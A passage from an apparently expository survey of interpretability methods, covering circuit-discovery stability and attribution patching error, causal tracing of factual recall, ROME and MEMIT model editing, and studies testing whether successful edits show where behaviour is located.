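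All 26 heads remained in the circuit. A search that starts from the original circuit is more likely to add heads than replace them, but the team also measured the direct effect of every head in the model, and no new name mover stood out. The same S-inhibition heads had the largest effect on the name movers' queries.

The algorithm held up less well than the list of heads. If the model flags both names as repeats, it must use something else to choose between them, and the order of the names seems to matter. Both the model and the new circuit do better when "Mary" comes first. The previous token head L2H2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, so Nainani and colleagues suspect that it determines which repeat the later heads suppress. They left a detailed account to future work.

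### Attribution patching and its errors

Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit largely by hand. Automated searches score every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value of each head count as separate inputs. Patching each of them on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Most automated searches therefore estimate the effects with attribution patching, which replaces the patch with a linear approximation:

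estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation, by the difference between the activation's values in the two runs. For a vector, it multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so EAP can score every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

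The attribution patching estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation. If the output is instead the square of an activation that is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, patching the 3 into the first run raises the output from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient of the square at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, half of the true effect.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured such errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, half the curvature times the square of the change. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact. They found that most of the error comes from curvature in the network after the patched component, the same property that makes noising and denoising disagree. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large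 as the patched neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (a correlation of 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows it as a percentage, with the correction applied in one step or in five smaller steps.

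| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, later years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The uncorrected error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent across the fourteen combinations of model and task, and was at least 41 per cent on every factual task. On names in Pythia-410M, the activations change so much between prompts that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

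On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching mostly preserves the ranking of heads, so its errors in effect size matter less. It found 19 of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, and the corrected version found all of them. The previous token head L4H11 ranked seventh by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to twelfth.

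Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example of the square, the score is 4 / 4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. For L4H11 it was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of patching one component at a time, so it would still miss redundant components.

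### How much circuits vary between samples

An automated search scores each edge on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would change with another sample.

They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small by patching one edge at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So the effects differ from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly, and the approximation adds noise.

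They then repeated whole searches using EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 score 80 / 120, or 0.67. The table shows the average index for three ways of changing the prompts.

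| Change between searches | All models and tasks | GPT-2 small, names |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.67 |
| Generate a new set of prompts | 0.790 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.89 |

The averages for all models don't cover the same cases, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject–verb agreement task. On the five combinations of model and task where they report all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

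Oddly, resampling changes the circuits more than new or reworded prompts do. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. Some of the resampled circuits also matched the full model poorly. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with it on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 or 16 per cent for circuits found with new or reworded prompts. We can learn little about the model from differences between circuits that fail this often.

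Choices in the method also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues varied several of these choices at once across 330 searches in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a later year. The resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, while the edge from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5 per cent. This fits the team's suggestion that the circuits may share a stable core of edges while the others vary. The Jaccard index can't show such a core because it counts every edge equally.

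Better estimates and more data can remove some of the variation. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient over its steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiplied the change in each step by that step's gradient and added the results. If an activation changes by 0.9 in a step where the gradient is 1 and by 0.1 in a step where it is 5, EAP-IG gives 1 × 3 = 3, while the new method gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The new method's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. In image-recognition models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the search used more data.

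Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. The automated circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small average 0.67, so they would not count as stable.

### Whether different circuits share a mechanism

Two circuits can consist of different edges and still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this in their study of copying in Pythia models. The model is given a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. The team kept this task fixed but drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in the training data. They added a mixed control condition and ran three searches per condition.

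In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, which suggested some specialization. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even when two searches used the same kind of words, most of the edges they found appeared in only one of the two circuits.

The team tested whether the band-specific edges helped specifically on their own band by adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions and measuring accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, edges found for only one band raised accuracy on that band by 0.756 and on the others by an average of 0.733. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band. At most 2 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the shared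 ones.

Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the core of edges that met this requirement kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the core and a full circuit. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If several routes can do the same work, a search that removes edges one at a time has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps.

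To check that the test could detect separate mechanisms as well as shared ones, the team also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules in these six models had a Jaccard index of only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

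The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on common words reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92.1 per cent on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rare words contain more edges. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked across frequency bands, but the team did not test the name task.

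*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reaches the opposite result in GPT-2 small when the method varies too, including the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric and circuit size. The resulting circuits agreed in function barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), though they were still more stable than random circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one kind of corruption, and changed only the words. The two results are compatible if, as Miller and colleagues argue, changing the ablation or corrupted prompt changes the task.

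### Stability guarantees

Another response is to keep only the edges that don't depend on a few particular prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing search method in a vote:

1. Delete each prompt from the data set at random with a fixed probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge ends up in the circuit.
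3. Include an edge if the counts show, with high confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ. Exclude it if its chance of being left out is above τ.
4. Leave undecided edges out of the final circuit.

The team proves that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, each decided edge keeps its status after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

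The team's image models used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which makes r equal to 1, so the guarantee covers a change of one example. Tolerating ten changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 94 per cent of the prompts each time, which only works with a large data set.

The voting also made the circuits smaller. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100 per cent accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the model's edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30 per cent to do the same. On prompts that differed from those used in the search, the certified circuit reached its best accuracy with 40 per cent fewer edges than the ordinary circuit.

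The guarantee covers the search and not the mechanism, so if attribution patching underrates a head such as L4H11 on nearly every subsample, the vote will consistently leave out its edges. It also doesn't cover a new sentence structure, which replaces every prompt at once. *CIRCUS* (2026) similarly counts how often edges survive, but it varies the researcher's settings instead of the data, and it sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. Its experiments cover only short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

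### Heads, roles, edges and scores

On the name task, the list of heads has held up best of any part of the circuit. Path patching found the same 26 heads on all three types of sentence, and attribution patching picked out nearly all of the most important heads. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also find many of the same heads without patching. They start from the components that write the answer. Wherever a head attends strongly, they remove contributions of earlier components from its input until the attention falls below a threshold. They then repeat this for the components whose contributions they removed. This gives a separate circuit for each prompt and doesn't require a corrupted prompt.

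The heads keep their general roles across prompts, but the information that directs them can change. Name movers copy names on every type of sentence. The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from a repeated name, but in the new sentences that name can be Mary as well as John, so Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads. Franco and colleagues found that the heads in GPT-2 small receive different signals depending on the order of the names, and that the circuits for individual prompts cluster by that order. In Pythia-160M, the circuits cluster by wording instead.

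The exact edges are much less stable, and resampling is only part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates, and the circuits grouped by template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. The team concludes that a task people can phrase in countless ways may have no single comprehensive circuit. Makou and colleagues kept the sentence structure fixed, so their results on word rarity don't show whether this is true. On the name task, at least, the circuit kept its old edges and gained new ones when the sentence structure changed.

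A circuit's faithfulness score can change even when the circuit doesn't. The score for the same 26 heads went from 0.895 to 2.586, and the second score is so high because the knockout removed a signal that the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues consider extreme scores on single prompts largely harmless, since they tend to come from prompts on which the model is almost undecided. That doesn't explain the 2.586, which is a ratio of averages over 200 prompts on which the model still had a clear preference of 1.227.

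## Causal tracing of facts and where edits succeed

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising to look for where such facts are stored. They concluded that GPT models recall facts in the middle MLP layers, and they changed individual facts by editing one of those layers. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the localization. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later compared the localization results with edit success for each fact and found almost no relation between them.

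### Blurring the subject

Meng and colleagues named their method causal tracing. Its corrupted prompt has the same words as the clean one, but the researcher blurs the subject's name by adding random noise to its vectors. For the Space Needle prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Run it again with noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
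3. Repeat the blurred run, but at one position and one layer put back the state saved in step 1. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Record how much of the probability comes back.

Two differences summarize the result:

damage = P(clean) − P(blurred)

tracing effect = P(blurred, one state restored) − P(blurred)

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single most effective hidden state recovered an average of 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

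The states with large effects were in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to turn those states into its prediction. The other was the last token of the subject (the "le" in "Needle", which the model splits in two) in the middle layers, peaking at layer 15. Meng and colleagues present this second site as a discovery.

A restored state contains everything earlier layers wrote at that position, so restoring it doesn't show which components wrote the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

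They also restored a clean state while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the blurred run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs to their blurred values instead produced no such change. A natural reading is that a clean state in a low layer identifies only the subject, and the MLP layers above it still have to add the fact, while a state in a higher layer already contains it.

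From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle layers. If so, a researcher should be able to write a new fact into just one of them.

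### ROME and MEMIT

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this. It changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, W, which multiplies a vector computed from the input to produce the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a memory. The vector going in is a key that identifies the subject, and the vector coming out is a value that holds facts about it. To change a fact, ROME finds the subject's key k\*, chooses a new value v\*, and replaces W with

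Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually take. The update uses C to disturb existing memories as little as possible. The added matrix is "rank one," meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

As a small example of the update, suppose C is the identity matrix, so that it drops out. The subject's key is (1, 0), the old value is (2, 0) and the desired value is (0, 3). Then Λ is (−2, 3), and the update adds Λ times the first entry of the input key to the output. The subject's key now gives (0, 3). A key of (0, 1) is orthogonal to the subject's, so its output stays the same. A key of (0.5, 0.9) receives half of the change, which is how an edit can leak to similar subjects.

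ROME averages the key at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so that the key doesn't depend on one sentence. It uses gradient descent to find the new value, which is the MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's completion of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the subject is.

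Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a data set of 21,919 false facts, to test whether such edits hold up. One of these is that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On 7,500 of the records, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100.0 per cent of edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited prompts, but for similar subjects it left the true answer more probable in only 40.4 per cent of cases.

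Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at each layer and for different tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best at layer 18, close to where tracing had peaked. They took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

ROME changes one fact at a time and was meant as a tool for studying fact storage. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. The team again used causal tracing to choose where to edit. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, holding the MLP layers to their blurred outputs made a large difference up to layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8.

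MEMIT first finds the state that the subject's last token should have at layer 8 to convey the new fact. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because each edit alters the input to later layers, MEMIT recomputes the remainder after every step. After 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent after 10,000 ROME edits in a row.

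### Noise, windows and metrics

The tracing results that motivated these edits depend on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject either by adding noise or by replacing it with the other prompt's subject. When they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token, they found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but not with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, regardless of how many layers they restored at once in this experiment.

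Noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, word replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't claim that the peak for facts is an illusion. They recommend word replacement where possible because noise produces inputs outside the model's training distribution.

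Zhang and Nanda's evidence for this concern comes from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a name swap, they worked as usual but with the names' roles reversed. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the signal from the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise. So noise had both removed the information about the names and disrupted the heads that use it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns names rather than facts.

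Meng and colleagues report that causal tracing is robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as highly sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, they note, the model can still give the right answer.

Restoring several layers at once also changes the result. Meng and colleagues restored a window of adjacent MLP layers and assigned the combined effect to the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Using the original study's noise corruption and probability metric, they found that the window gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, while single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone. Restoring them together also keeps corrupted information from passing between them. The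 effect should therefore be attributed to the whole window, and Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

Restoring a window of layers also distorts results near the ends of the network. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten layers, the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. With smaller windows, the peaks for many facts moved towards the first and last layers.

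Even the emphasis on the subject's last token depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token over all layers and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the subject. With word replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

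### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether researchers can use causal tracing to choose where to edit a model. They worked mainly with GPT-J and numbered its 28 layers from 1, so in their numbering MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 and ROME edits layer 6 by default. From a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, to ensure that the model held the knowledge they were trying to locate.

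For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in windows of five and took the largest effect over all positions in the prompt. They used this effect as each layer's tracing score, measured on the usual recovery scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full return to the clean value), but with probabilities instead of logit differences.

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the blurred run. A layer that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

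Causal tracing effects did not always peak in the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. For many facts, the effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME edits at layer 6 succeeded for almost all facts, and the rest of the study tries to explain why.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6 and at eight others spread from layer 1 to layer 28. They measured success mainly by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

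rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raised the new answer from 0.01 to 0.90 would score 0.89 / 0.99, or 0.90.

The correlation between a fact's trace strength at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive.

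The team also tested how well the layer, the tracing score, or both predicted an edit's rewrite score. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing score alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

### Five editing problems

The mismatch might arise because editing inserts a false fact, while causal tracing restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. They illustrate these with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain".

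| Editing problem | What the edit should do | Variance explained by layer (%) | Most that tracing adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | make the model answer "Sweden" | 67.7 to 94.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | make it give the answer it gave when the subject was blurred | 6.7 to 75.1 | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" less probable | 64.3 to 92.5 | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more probable | 38.3 to 90.5 | 1.1 |
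| Fact Forcing | make it answer "Spain" although the subject is blurred | 34.5 to 69.7 | 3.2 |

The ranges cover four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The five-layer methods could change exactly the layers that the tracing window had restored, but this did not strengthen the relationship between tracing results and edit success.

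Knowing the location of a fact added almost nothing to erasing or strengthening it, the edits where one would expect it to help most. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, where the gain was 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for fine-tuning five. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it uses the same blurred input as causal tracing and also aims to bring back the true answer.

Hase and colleagues compared the editing problems and found that tracing gives some guidance on how to repair a blurred prompt, but very little on how to change the answer to a normal one. With normal prompts, tracing helped little whether the edit aimed at a false answer, the true answer or the answer the model gives to a blurred prompt. It also made little difference whether the edit raised or lowered a probability, which leaves the blurred input as the feature that mattered.

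The 3.2 points are a share of the total variance. The layer left 36.6 per cent of it unexplained in that case, and tracing accounted for about an eleventh of this remainder. The effect is real, but Hase and colleagues conclude that even in Fact Forcing it is better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

### Whether there was anything left to explain

The figure of 94.7 per cent seems to reflect little more than whether an edit was made at the last layer tested, layer 28. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every other layer, which left little variation there for any measurement to predict. The paper's regression errors support this interpretation, since they imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. It would have been 0.31 if every edit at layer 28 had scored 0 and every other edit had scored 1.

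The checks with other measures are therefore more informative than the main result. The table shows the share of variance explained for ROME and Error Injection in GPT-J.

| Measure of success | Layer alone (%) | Tracing alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Rewrite score, only facts with concentrated traces | 92.7 | 2.0 | 92.9 |
| Success on paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
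| Leaving similar subjects unchanged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

Paraphrases are the best test of the objection because the layer explains little more than a quarter of the variance in their scores, which left plenty of room for tracing to explain more. Tracing added only 2.4 points. On the average of the three scores, facts with stronger traces were somewhat harder to edit at most layers, so the small contribution from tracing there does not support editing at the layers it identifies.

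Hase and colleagues found the same result for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers (second row). This addresses the possibility that every fact is spread thinly over many layers, so that any edit would hit part of it.

The conclusion held under several other changes. Localizing by setting MLP outputs to zero in an otherwise normal run, instead of restoring clean states, predicted edit success no better. Measuring the trace only at the last subject token, where ROME edits, gave no positive correlation at any layer. Using the measures of Meng and colleagues without rescaling gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6. On zsRE, a data set of factual questions, the edit layer explained 79.5 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores and tracing alone explained 4.2 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, tracing again added the most with Fact Forcing, about two points.

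Rewrite scores hit a ceiling, so the main figure is a poor measure of how much the layer matters. But tracing also fails on the measures that vary, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain its failure.

### Averages and single facts

Meng and colleagues compared averages to test whether edits generalize best in the part of the network where tracing peaks. Hase and colleagues held the layer fixed and tested whether facts with stronger traces there were easier to edit there. Tracing can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose traces peak at layer 5 for half of the facts and at layer 15 for the other half, and all the traces are broad. Their average may peak at layer 10. If edits at layer 10 work best for every fact, the average trace identifies the best layer to edit, but the individual traces do not.

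The regressions can't show whether the average trace predicts which layers are best to edit. They treat layer as a categorical variable, so they attribute every difference in edit success between layers to the layer itself, including any difference the average trace would have predicted. The direct evidence is the layer sweep by Meng and colleagues, which compared two curves in one model. Two curves that each rise and fall once will look alike whenever they peak in the same part of the network.

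Traces of single facts may also be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where models hold facts, traced the same facts with different wordings. The trace for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence, and the trace for the Space Needle peaked at layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but if wording can move the peak by eight layers, measurement error could hide a real relation between tracing and editing. It would not easily turn a positive relation into the slightly negative one at layer 6.

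### Newer models

Hase and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models larger than GPT-J. In the broadest later test, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a refined version of ROME and compared several ways of choosing which layer to edit. The table gives the percentage of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly for zsRE and WikiBio, a data set with longer statements about people.

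| Data set and model | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Best single layer | Best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| zsRE, LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| zsRE, Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 85.8 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| WikiBio, GPT-2 XL | not tested | 68.9 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| WikiBio, LLaMA2-7B | not tested | 88.2 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| WikiBio, Gemma3-12B | not tested | 68.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

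Tracing did better than the average of three random layers on zsRE, though only by 0.1 points in LLaMA2-7B. It fell short of the best single layer in every row, by as much as 17 points. The team chose the layers in the last two columns by their results on the test facts, which gives those columns an unfair advantage. A fairer comparison is to test edits at every layer on a separate tenth of the data and use the best layer. On zsRE in Gemma3-12B, that gave 93.3 per cent, still above the 85.8 for tracing. Tracing also sometimes took about as long as this exhaustive search.

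The last two columns differ little in most rows, which is also consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. One well-chosen layer works for nearly all facts, so locating each fact separately would gain little, even with perfect knowledge of the best layer. The exception is WikiBio in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B, where using the best layer for each fact could still add six to eight points.

The best layer to edit also depends on the metric. On zsRE in Gemma3-12B, layer 18 was best for the edited question itself, layer 40 for paraphrases, and layer 11 for leaving other facts unchanged. Editing random layers in this model scored higher on paraphrases than editing the traced layer (76.9 against 70.4 per cent) but did more damage to unrelated facts.

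Datta and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between each fact's trace and its edits, but they report that Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis confirmed the weak relation between the two in further models. Their own method, which uses the gradients for the old and new answers to choose a layer, outscored tracing by an average of about 2 per cent on an overall measure in GPT-2 XL. That gain is modest, and the larger differences in the table are a better guide to what tracing misses.

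Other recent work is divided between choosing layers by tracing and choosing them by measured performance. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites Hase and colleagues as its reason for using measured performance. Its search of the early and middle layers for MEMIT in GPT-J picked layers 2 to 4, whereas tracing had picked 3 to 8. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers of a Gemma3 model that handles images and text. The traced layers did better on four of five measures, mostly by less than half a point, and worse on the fifth. The last layers are a weak baseline, since they were the one place where ROME failed in GPT-J.

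Tracing is still used by default. *Moir* (2026) traced six models to choose the layers for MEMIT. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the effect peaked at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original tracing experiments on Gemma-2-2B and used the results to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing, but it also compared eight candidate ranges on 1,000 CounterFact records. The evidence supports making such comparisons, because tracing can suggest a region to try but trial edits are needed to choose the layer.

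### Why edits work away from the trace

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing identifies which internal states carry the information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires finding where a change to the weights will best alter the model's output. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. The best layer to edit need not be one that tracing identifies, because a transformer builds up information gradually, over many layers. A strong enough edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. They sum up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

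They did not test this hypothesis, and they saw a problem with it. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the stream. The two teams cite the same study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues in 2021, for nearly opposite claims. Meng and colleagues cite it to show that layers can be swapped with little effect, and Hase and colleagues to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if only swaps between distant layers are harmful. That would fit the idea that any of several neighbouring layers could hold a fact, but it would not explain why ROME still works at layer 1 or layer 25. Other researchers have tried to explain the mismatch through hidden pathways that a patch can activate, or through better localization methods.

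Causal tracing did identify the best token to edit, the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at any other token. In the sweep by Meng and colleagues, edits at earlier or later tokens either failed to carry over to paraphrases or also changed the model's outputs about other subjects. Zhang and Nanda found that tracing results depend on the metric, which makes the trace alone weaker evidence for this choice, but the editing results support it independently.

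The choice of MLP layers over attention relies less on tracing, because both kinds of layer can have large tracing effects. Editing experiments were needed to show that MLP weights are the better target. Hase and colleagues also have reservations about the evidence for the choice of token, which consists of averages. A comparison for each fact, like the one they ran for layers, would be a stronger test.

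## What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers often check a localization by editing the place it identified. If the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that the behaviour is located there. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way when ROME edits generalized best near the peak of their causal traces. Hase and colleagues note that such an edit doesn't show whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether the behaviour could change without an edit at that place, or whether editing another place would have worked better. Answering these questions requires editing other places too.

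### Edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) made this comparison for truthfulness. They started from inference-time intervention, a published method for steering a model towards truthful answers. The method trains a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and picks the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. It then adds to each of these heads' outputs a vector pointing from the average output for untruthful answers to the average for truthful ones. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

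Wang and Veitch applied the same recipe to 16 random sets of 16 heads, which did much worse than the chosen heads and often had no noticeable effect. But the recipe uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the added vectors, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. To remove this bias, they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the added vectors on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, with an objective that developers normally use to align whole models. To get an upper limit, they ran the same training without restricting it to particular heads.

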